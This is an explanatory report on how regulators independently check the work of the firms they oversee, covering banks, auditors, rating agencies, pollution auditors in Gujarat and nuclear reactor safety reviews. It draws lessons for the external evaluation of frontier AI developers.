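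The cuts do not directly affect most examiners, who work for the 12 regional Reserve Banks rather than the Washington division that sets policy. In October 2026 Bowman announced that she would group the examination work into five regions, each under one accountable leader. Examiners will stay in their current offices and keep examining the same banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

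Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly supports each side. Examiners had found the bank's main weakness, so more expertise would not obviously have saved it, and Bowman seems right that somebody needed the authority and the nerve to act. But a complaint about a bank's modelling can look like a quibble over documentation until the bank fails. Examiners told to focus on material financial risks will have to guess early which complaints matter, and experienced staff are likely to guess better.

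### What German banks predicted and what happened

A bank has a reason to understate its risk if its supervisor accepts the bank's own estimate. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank could use its own predictions of default to calculate how much capital it needed, once supervisors had approved its models. The formula estimates losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. Suppose the rules applied to Pellworth's $10 billion of loans. With the formula's standard assumptions for lending to companies, the bank would need about $919 million of capital if it predicted that 2 percent of borrowers would default each year, and about $739 million, or $180 million less, if it predicted 1 percent.

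German banks moved to this system at different times, so some loans came under it while others stayed under the older rules. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) compares the two groups using records of individual loans. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' models had predicted. Loans made under the new system also defaulted more often and lost more money than those under the old one, although banks had to hold much less capital against them.

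*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a paper based on the German central credit register, found that banks did not underestimate default rates for loans that remained under the traditional rules, where a low estimate saved them no capital. If the financial crisis of 2008, which came soon after the new rules, had simply made all forecasts look too optimistic, those estimates would have been too low as well. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had made under the new system, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier. In a later version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks with most to gain understated their risks most, a pattern that is hard to explain by bad luck or poor statistics alone.

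Behn and colleagues argue for simpler and more transparent rules, because supervisors find it difficult to detect when a bank is using a complicated model to understate its risk. An AI developer whose product launch depends on its own risk estimate has a similar reason to understate it. Detecting this would be harder than it was in Germany, where thousands of borrowers repaid or defaulted within a few years and economists could count them. Nobody has a comparable record for the rare and severe harms that most worry people about AI.

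### The Federal Reserve's stress test

A supervisor can also estimate for itself how banks would fare in a recession. Each year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession, with a jump in unemployment and sharp falls in house and share prices. Large banks send it detailed data, including a record of every company loan of $1 million or more. The Federal Reserve runs its own models on these data to project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters.

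Suppose Pellworth starts with capital equal to 12 percent of its assets, adjusted for risk, and the Federal Reserve's models show this falling to 9.2 percent at the worst point, a drop of 2.8 percentage points. The Federal Reserve adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points, and requires Pellworth to hold the sum, 3.3 percent, on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5 percent. If Pellworth's capital later falls below the combined 7.8 percent, the rules restrict its dividends and bonuses. The Federal Reserve's result sets the requirement even if Pellworth thinks its own models are better.

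Examiners are still needed alongside the test. If Pellworth has graded a bad loan as a good one, the mistake enters the Federal Reserve's calculation, and somebody has to open the loan file to find it. The test also covers only the dangers officials think of. Its main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low interest rates, but Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet due to take the test, failed after rates had risen.

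Banks have long complained that they cannot see the models that determine how much capital they need. Bowman (2026) told the Senate banking committee that in October 2025 the Federal Reserve had proposed to publish the models, its framework for designing scenarios, and the scenarios for the 2026 stress test. She presented this as a gain in public accountability. University economists could look for mistakes that the Federal Reserve's staff had missed. But a bank that knows the models can also buy assets whose risk the models understate, much as an AI developer could train a model on the questions in a published test. The supervisor could limit this by publishing the method but keeping the scenario secret until it has recorded what each bank owns.

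### Auditors, Enron and Arthur Andersen

People who buy a company's shares or bonds rely mostly on experts the company hires. Every company listed on an American stock exchange has to publish annual accounts and pay an outside accounting firm to audit them. The auditors count goods in warehouses, ask customers to confirm what they owe, trace a sample of sales back to contracts and question managers about their estimates. They give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects. Auditors follow detailed professional standards and can see almost everything inside the company, so their access and methods are close to those of bank examiners, but the company can replace them.

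Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client and decided to do so. According to an email about the meeting, Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to how Enron dealt with partnerships that kept debts and losses out of its published accounts. In March 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work because Enron had complained about him.

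That autumn Enron reduced its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and collapsed.

In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made directors who are independent of management responsible for hiring the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that oversees audits to protect investors (PCAOB, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.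 Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee. This makes its inspectors independent of the accounting firms they inspect, although those firms still depend on the companies they audit.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

PCAOB inspectors examine firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms once every three years. Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the inspectors pick most audits because they look risky and a few at random. They read the auditors' working papers to judge whether the evidence was good enough to support the opinion. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of a published report. The board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months, as it did in September with two earlier reports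 (PCAOB, 2026).

The six largest firms have improved a great deal. The table shows the percentage of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, using figures from Ho and Flook. The first four firms listed are the Big Four.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| Ernst & Young | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Big Four together | 26 | 20 | 8 |
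| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 |
| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 |

A deficiency means the auditor did too little work to justify the opinion, and the company's accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), the audit industry's own body, counted only one correction of published accounts among the 312 audits inspected at these firms in 2025. The deficiency figures overstate how often audits in general are deficient, because inspectors seek out audits that are more likely to have problems. Some other parts of the industry do much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they checked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

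Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is more suspicious, calculating that chance would produce the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 percent only once in 14,000 times and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14 and 17 percent. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. By law, an accounting firm can privately challenge a draft report with the board and then ask the SEC to review the final version. Two of the Big Four's reports are dated three and nine weeks later than the other two, and the author wonders whether the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected.

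He admits this is speculation, and there is no direct evidence of it for these four firms. The SEC does sometimes change a result. In another batch of 2026 reports, PCAOB (2026) announced that it had updated one after an SEC decision. The calculation about luck also assumes that inspectors chose and judged audits the same way in both years, which outsiders cannot check.

The rate seems to depend on the inspectors' strictness as well as the auditors' work. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the Big Four's rate rose from only 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023. Accounting firms complained privately that inspectors had started to count minor errors, according to a press report on the Indian accountants' site CAalley. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes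 a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, which found that the number of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen abroad since 2022. That rise doesn't settle whether American auditors have improved or American inspectors have become less strict.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. In May 2026 the board set up a council of outsiders to advise on changing its inspections. According to PCAOB (2026), the council has discussed an approach that takes more account of each firm's own quality-control system. This might let a smaller staff oversee more audit work, but it would also shift inspectors' attention away from individual audits, where they can see for themselves whether the auditors did the work.

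### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA down to what traders call junk. Its experts look at the borrower's accounts and prospects, and often talk to its managers. Many investment funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a lower rating can cost a borrower a lot of money. But the agencies have made notorious mistakes. Milidonis notes in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* that the three largest still rated Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers as safe investments days before they went bankrupt. The agency Moody's later had to downgrade 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

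The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so these failures don't prove that fees were to blame. A change in the 1970s provides a better test. Moody's and Standard and Poor's both originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's followed in 1974. For those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid Standard and Poor's.

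*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Standard and Poor's bond ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid Standard and Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, Standard and Poor's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only where the agency had a stronger motive to please issuers, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

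Ratings may have risen because agencies had better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. An issuer that pays for a rating may tell the agency more about its business, and some of that information will be reassuring. This could also explain why ratings rose for weaker bonds, where inside information is most useful. It is less clear why better information would raise ratings particularly where the expected fees were high.

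Two other studies, both cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), add support to the worry about fees. The first compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that charges issuers and one that charges investors. The gap was wider where the agency that charged issuers appeared to have more business at stake. The second looked inside one agency and found that the team that monitored complex mortgage-related securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

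On balance, the research on ratings suggests that being paid by issuers makes agencies more generous and may make them better informed. None of these studies assigned the payment system at random, so other changes in the bond market could account for part of what they found. The same trade-off could arise in AI. A developer may give an evaluator it has chosen more help and access than it would give one it had not chosen, but that evaluator may also become more lenient.

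### The randomised trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues did assign it at random, but to auditors of factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

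Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a new system. In that half:

- the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice;
- a central pool of money that the researchers had raised paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings;
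- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers sent engineers to repeat readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

The auditors the plants had chosen gave badly misleading results. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, and the engineers placed 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

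Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance. Audit firms that worked in both halves of the trial at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Plants had reason to care what the auditors reported, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten during the year before the trial.

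The trial cannot show that central payment made the auditors honest, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Higher pay, random assignment and the repeat visits may each have mattered. The researchers present some evidence, from outside the random comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the parts need one another. Repeat visits alone would do little, for example, if an auditor could still win business by being known as lenient. The changes didn't eliminate false reports. Auditors still put 39 percent of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the engineers' readings.

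That argument about repeat visits applies to American auditing. Much like the engineers, PCAOB inspectors check a sample of audits after the fact, but the company still chooses its auditor and negotiates the fee. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors.

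The researchers warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries. Large accounting firms may resist their clients better than a small laboratory selling cheap pollution reports, because they have a reputation and a great deal of money to lose. Andersen, however, failed to resist despite having both. For AI, a government could copy the assignment and the central payment fairly easily by charging all developers a fee and keeping a list of qualified evaluators. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second team could rerun an automated test, but not an evaluator's judgement that the model is safe to release, and a developer would gain most from leniency in that judgement.

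## Nuclear power, where public laboratories check the operator's calculations

Nuclear regulators can rarely check a result by repeating a measurement, as an engineer in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by taking another at the same chimney. They most need to know how a reactor would behave in an accident it has never had, and nobody will deliberately cause one to find out. The company that wants to run the reactor therefore submits a calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can repeat it with its own computer programs, many of which government laboratories wrote and tested against experiments.

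### A reactor's safety analysis

Suppose a made-up utility, Tarnbrook, wants to build a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. It applies first for a construction permit and then for an operating licence, the two steps by which most American plants were licensed. At each step it has to submit a safety analysis, with a description of the plant and calculations of what would happen if a pipe broke, a pump failed or the power lines went down.

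The main difficulty is that operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat, about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and about 1 percent two hours later. In Tarnbrook's reactor, 1 percent is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away 48 tonnes of water an hour. If 100 tonnes of water cover the fuel and no pump works, the water will drop below the top of the fuel in about two hours. The metal tubes that hold the fuel then heat up. Once they are hot enough, they react with the steam, which releases more heat as well as hydrogen, an explosive gas.

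Tarnbrook must show that its emergency pumps would prevent this even if the largest pipe suddenly broke. NRC rules for ordinary water-cooled reactors limit the temperature of the tubes to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Tarnbrook calculates a peak of 1,900°F using the reactor manufacturer's computer model. The NRC has usually examined the model already. A manufacturer can submit a calculation method for separate approval in a document called a topical report. The agency expected to deal with 24 of these reports in the 2026 budget year, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

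### What an accident code calculates

NRC engineers read the analysis, question the company and choose a few calculations to redo, usually those where the margin is thin or the design is unfamiliar.

They use a program, or code, called TRACE for the early stages of an accident. It divides the reactor and its pipes into small compartments and tracks the water, steam and heat in each one. If a compartment holds 500 kilograms of water, gains 20 kilograms a second from its neighbour and loses 50 a second through a broken pipe, it will hold 497 kilograms a tenth of a second later. TRACE does sums like this for every compartment, along with others for pressure, speed and boiling, then repeats them all for the next fraction of a second.

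Suppose the NRC's run gives a peak of 2,050°F, because TRACE predicts that more of the emergency water escapes through the break. The reactor still passes, but its margin falls from 300 degrees to 150. The engineers also know which assumption matters most, and can ask Tarnbrook for better evidence on it or for a lower limit on the reactor's power.

A different code, MELCOR, covers severe accidents, in which the fuel melts. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico develops it for the NRC. An analyst enters the dimensions of the plant, the amount of radioactive material in the fuel, the equipment available, and a list of what goes wrong and when. She might assume that an earthquake cuts off all outside power and the plant's batteries last four hours. MELCOR produces a timeline, which might show the fuel starting to melt after eight hours, breaking through the steel reactor vessel after 14,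 and the surrounding building leaking after 30. It also estimates how much of each radioactive substance escapes. Another code combines that estimate with weather and population data to calculate the doses that people nearby would receive. The analyst can then change the battery life to eight hours and see how much more time there would be for an evacuation.

MELCOR's results are much less certain than TRACE's. The physics of a melting core is hard to observe, and two competent analysts using the same code to model the same plant can get different answers. The company's calculation and the regulator's may also share mistakes. NuScale, which designs small reactors, based its accident code on one from the Idaho National Laboratory, and the company and the regulator rely on many of the same experiments. If the results of one of those experiments were misleading, the two calculations could agree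 and both be wrong.

### The laboratories and what the NRC pays them

Engineers can trust an accident code only as far as somebody has compared it with real events, so the laboratories run experiments as well as write software. Between 1978 and 1985, researchers at the Idaho laboratory drained the cooling water from a small working reactor and measured what happened. Oak Ridge heated pieces of used fuel to see which radioactive substances came out, and Sandia raised the pressure inside scale models of reactor buildings until they failed. A private company would have little reason to pay for such work, and the results would be less persuasive if it did.

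The US government set up the oldest of these laboratories to build the atomic bomb, before there was a nuclear industry to regulate. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This makes it easier to recruit specialists whom a government department could not afford. Some of the same laboratories now also test AI models.

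Across the research lines in its budget, the NRC spent $69.3 million in the 2025 budget year. For 2026 it received $66.2 million for research, about 7 percent of its total budget of $971.5 million. The money covers outside work and the agency's own research staff, equal to 163 full-time posts, but the research lines do not show how much goes to the laboratories. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2026), in *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, counted $22.3 million of NRC-funded research at all federally funded R&D centres in 2025. Up to $5 million of that went to a separate centre that studies nuclear waste. The laboratories therefore received between $17 million and $22 million, or between a quarter and a third of the NRC's research spending. This share is approximate, because the NRC can also pay laboratories from other parts of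 its budget.

Nuclear companies ultimately pay for most of this. Fees cover 84 percent of the NRC's 2026 budget. An applicant pays by the hour for the review of its application, while annual charges on all licence holders fund most of the research. As with drug reviews, Tarnbrook helps pay for the people who check its work but can't choose them.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, most of them American. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where mistakes could badly harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking was expensive or exposed sensitive information. Citing nuclear safety and the life sciences as benchmarks, they suggested that a government auditing advanced AI might need hundreds of staff. But their nuclear case covered computer security at power plants rather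 than reactor accidents, and they did not measure whether public auditors did better work than private ones.

### Outside reviewers and resident inspectors

Tarnbrook's application also goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time experts, many of them retired from laboratories, universities or the industry. It reviews safety studies and licence applications and advises the NRC on reactor hazards and on whether its safety standards are adequate, as Winston & Strawn's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) explains. The committee questions the company and the NRC's staff, usually in public, and publishes its conclusions in a letter, but the NRC does not have to follow its advice.

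In 1956 the committee doubted that anyone knew enough to guarantee the safety of an experimental reactor planned for a site near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, approved construction anyway and at first kept the committee's letter from the public. Congress responded the following year by giving the committee legal standing. It made the committee's review of reactor applications compulsory and required the commission to publish the committee's reports. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

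Once Tarnbrook's plant is running, the NRC posts resident inspectors there, usually at least two. They are federal employees who live nearby, have offices at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it without warning. They watch the control room, check that pumps and valves work, read the maintenance records and ask why a repair is late. The agency moves them to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Specialists from regional offices visit for longer inspections on topics such as fire safety. The NRC combines their findings with performance data that the operators report. If it finds a serious danger, it can order a plant to shut down.

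Inspectors living next to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed a hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. By 2001 acid had been leaking onto the lid for years, and rust had repeatedly clogged air filters inside the building, but neither the company nor the inspectors connected the two. Staff at NRC headquarters, worried about cracks at similar plants, drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of that year, but they backed down when the company asked for more time, and let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the water in the reactor. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense.

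Anderson-Samways and colleagues ranked the NRC in the 88th percentile of federal agencies for the share of its staff with doctorates, but only in the 48th for fines on large companies. The fines ranking probably understates the NRC's power. A shutdown can cost an operator more than a million dollars a day, so the NRC has less need of fines.

### The emergency cooling dispute

Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, licensed reactors and paid for the laboratories' research. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated mock-up of a reactor. They let the hot, pressurised water escape as if a pipe had broken, then injected emergency water. Most of the emergency water flowed round the vessel and out through the break, although computer predictions had suggested that it would reach the core.

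The tests showed that engineers couldn't yet predict how the water would behave. They did not prove that real emergency systems would fail, because the mock-up had only one cooling loop and a large reactor has several. In June 1971 the commission issued interim criteria that limited the temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,300°F and prescribed how companies should do their calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the criteria were unsafe. Public hearings began in January 1972, continued on and off for a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

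The most damaging criticism came from the commission's own laboratories. Under questioning, engineers from Idaho and Oak Ridge said they doubted the codes and thought the criteria might not be cautious enough. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at Oak Ridge, named colleagues who shared his doubts. Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's director, wrote to the chairman of the commission that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments. Witnesses also said that Milton Shaw, who ran the commission's reactor development, had moved money from safety work on existing reactors to a newer type and had controlled which findings reached the regulatory staff.

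In December 1973 the commission adopted stricter criteria. It lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F, limited how much of each tube's wall could react with steam, and required companies to add 20 percent to the standard estimate of the heat from the fuel after shutdown. Another rule came almost directly from the Idaho result. It required companies to assume that, in the type of reactor the engineers had been imitating, any emergency water injected during the first rush of steam would be lost.

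When the Idaho researchers drained their small reactor a few years later, the fuel stayed cooler than the cautious calculations had predicted. In 1988 the NRC let companies use more realistic calculations if they accounted for the uncertainty. The commission had probably been right that emergency cooling would work, but its own scientists were right to object in 1971 because it did not yet have the evidence to support that claim.

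Their objections carried weight because they had run the tests and nobody could call them opponents of nuclear power. But they depended on the commission for funding. Weinberg later wrote that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post as director in 1973.

Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Critics had complained for years that one agency could not both promote reactors and judge them, and the cooling hearings had given them strong evidence. Energy policy drove the timing, and the Department of Energy (2021) explains the abolition as a response to changing needs, especially the oil embargoes. The NRC took over licensing, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took the laboratories and the development of new reactors. The law also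 gave the NRC the commission's research for what the NRC calls "confirmatory assessment", so it could order its own experiments instead of asking the promoters for results.

### Technical support organisations in Europe

European nuclear regulators tend to rely on technical support organisations, which are permanent bodies of scientists that do safety analysis for them. Unlike American national laboratories, these organisations usually work mainly on nuclear and radiation safety.

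Germany's equivalent is GRS, a non-profit company that develops its own accident codes and advises the federal environment ministry. The federal government owns 46 percent, Germany's technical inspection associations together own another 46 percent, and two states own the rest. The associations also sell testing services to industry, so GRS's ownership is less independent of industry than its non-profit status suggests. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, but GRS still works on waste, used fuel storage and foreign reactors whose accidents could affect Germans.

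Belgium used to rely on AVN, a private non-profit body that reactor operators hired and paid to inspect their plants. In 2008 its work and staff moved to Bel V, a new foundation controlled by the government's nuclear regulator. The operators still pay for the inspections.

France had the largest of these bodies, the IRSN, with roughly 1,700 staff, about three times as many as the regulator it advised. Its nuclear safety experts had belonged to the state agency that developed French reactors, but the government separated them from it in 2002. The IRSN published its safety opinions, so readers could see when the regulator had decided against its advice.

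In 2023 the French government proposed to merge the IRSN into the regulator. It was planning new reactors and argued that one organisation would work faster. The IRSN's unions and many of its scientists objected that experts would work under the people who made the decisions. Parliament rejected the merger in spring 2023 but approved it in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The law requires the new authority to keep the people who assess a case distinct from those who decide it, and to publish the results of expert work. However, the authority sets many of the details in its own internal rules.

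The merged authority still has the same scientists, at least for now, and they may be more useful working more closely with the inspectors. A regulator can employ its experts and still let outsiders see when it disagrees with them. In the American drug system, Tristan Massie's criticism of aducanumab became public although he worked for the agency that overruled him. But this depends on the regulator continuing to publish disagreements that embarrass it, whereas a separate institute could have published without the regulator's permission.

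### Fukushima

Japan had a technical support organisation, but it did not prevent the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization employed several hundred people to run analyses and inspections for the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. The agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Its officials rotated in from other parts of the ministry and often left before they had learned much about reactors.

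On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded most of its emergency generators. Fuel melted in three reactors. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared the plant for waves of about six metres. In 2008 its staff had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company treated the figure as hypothetical and commissioned more study. It gave the regulator the result four days before the tsunami.

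A commission appointed by Japan's parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made. It found that the regulators lacked expertise, depended on the companies for technical knowledge and had let the industry's interests shape the rules, which it called regulatory capture. In the early 1990s, for example, a government safety panel was considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electric power. The panel asked the power companies to write the explanation of why plants did not need to.

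The panel could have asked scientists elsewhere to do the same analysis. More laboratories would not have helped much while officials preferred not to know the answer. Japan created a new regulator outside the economy ministry in 2012, and two years later merged the technical support organisation into the regulator to give it its own scientists. France has since made a similar merger, but it did so to speed up decisions and had a much stronger regulator to begin with.

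### Laboratories that also promote nuclear power

The American laboratories have a milder form of the same conflict. The Department of Energy (2025) says its nuclear office supports the continued operation of existing reactors and the deployment of new ones, partly through the national laboratories. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes safety technology in the same research programme, but states the programme's aim as helping to unleash "America's energy dominance". For every dollar the NRC spent on research at federally funded centres in 2025, the department spent about $800. A laboratory director who wants to satisfy the department, as the larger customer, has to think about reactor development first.

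Federal law requires the NRC to look for conflicts of interest before it gives a laboratory work. In 2010, the inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* found that the agency was complying, but recommended that it consider commercial suppliers and record why it chose a laboratory instead. This kind of rule can stop engineers from reviewing a reactor they designed, but it can do little about a laboratory's general interest in seeing new reactors succeed, or about how few other places have the right equipment and codes.

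### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He complained that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for trying to remove trivial risks while ignoring the harm done by other sources of energy. He also said that charging applicants by the hour rewarded the NRC for taking longer. This is nearly the opposite of the usual criticism of the FDA's fees, which is that they make the agency too friendly to companies.

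The order requires:

- a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, with fixed caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover;
- a complete rewrite of the agency's regulations, with final rules due by November 2026;
- staff cuts, though some functions, such as licensing new reactors, may grow;
- a quicker route for designs that the energy or defence department has tested and that have shown they can work safely.

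The fee caps directly affect confirmatory analysis. If an engineer wants another month to rerun an accident calculation on a design that worries her, the agency may be unable to charge the applicant for the extra work. But a firm deadline could help by making reviewers concentrate on the few calculations that matter.

On the quicker route, the NRC may examine only the risks that come from new uses of a design, and may not revisit risks already addressed by the department that tested it. Evidence from a real reactor is valuable, and repeating sound work would be wasteful, but two trouble-free years provide almost no evidence about the accidents regulators plan for, which they expect perhaps once in 10,000 years of operation. Somebody still has to calculate the risk of those accidents, and somebody else has to check the calculation. If the Department of Energy tested the design, a department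 that promotes nuclear power will have settled questions that Congress gave to a separate regulator in 1974.

Trump also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, which rises in proportion to the dose. He said the models behind it lacked a sound scientific basis. Some scientists agree with him, but a committee of the US National Academies endorsed the assumption in 2006. The NRC's staff and advisers would normally settle such a question by weighing the evidence, but Trump's order gave them his conclusion first.

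Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving a reason. Ho Nieh became chairman in January 2026 and has overseen the order's implementation, according to Capito (2026), who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the agency. Nieh told that committee in May that safety remained the agency's top priority and that Congress also wanted it to enable the use of nuclear power (*Testimony of Ho K. Nieh*, 2026). He was referring to a 2024 law that passed with support from both parties before Trump returned to office.

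The NRC announced a large reorganisation in February 2026. In its budget request for 2027 it asked for less money for almost everything connected with independent checking:

| | 2026 budget | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| All NRC staff (full-time posts) | 2,802 | 2,606 |
| Research, all programmes | $66.2 million | $54.8 million |
| Research staff (full-time posts) | 163 | 141 |
| Oversight of operating reactors | $138.0 million | $129.0 million |
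| Licensing of new reactors | $42.8 million | $46.1 million |

Congress decides the final amounts. The NRC attributes the cuts to more efficient inspections, a focus on high-priority research, and a need to move staff from preparing for new designs to reviewing them. This is reasonable up to a point, because the agency expects to be reviewing seven construction permit applications for advanced reactors. But the research cuts include work on computer models, very small reactors and earthquake protection. Many of the new designs use gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead of water, so reviewers can't rely on models tested on water-cooled plants. Without a suitable model, a reviewer can still read the company's calculation but would struggle to repeat it.

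Trump also ordered the NRC to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires and limit its reviews of applications to issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. The committee was following the order by its July 2026 meeting and will do other work only if the commissioners direct it to, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*. It will still review Tarnbrook's application, because only Congress can remove that duty. But the committee began some of its most useful work without being asked. In 1966 its members pressed the Atomic Energy Commission on whether a melted core could break out of the building around it, and their persistence helped make emergency cooling a serious subject of research five years before the Idaho results became public.

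## Universities as a source of independent experts, and their limits in frontier AI

Universities supply regulators with trained people and independent research. Most of the statisticians at the FDA, the economists at central banks and the engineers who run nuclear accident simulations trained at universities. Professors can also investigate a product on their own initiative, without a regulator's request or a company's consent, and those with permanent posts can publish unwelcome results without losing a client.

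University experts still need evidence to work on. In drugs and finance, academics have made important discoveries using records that anyone could obtain. Frontier AI has fewer such records, and AI companies own most of the equipment.

### Rosiglitazone

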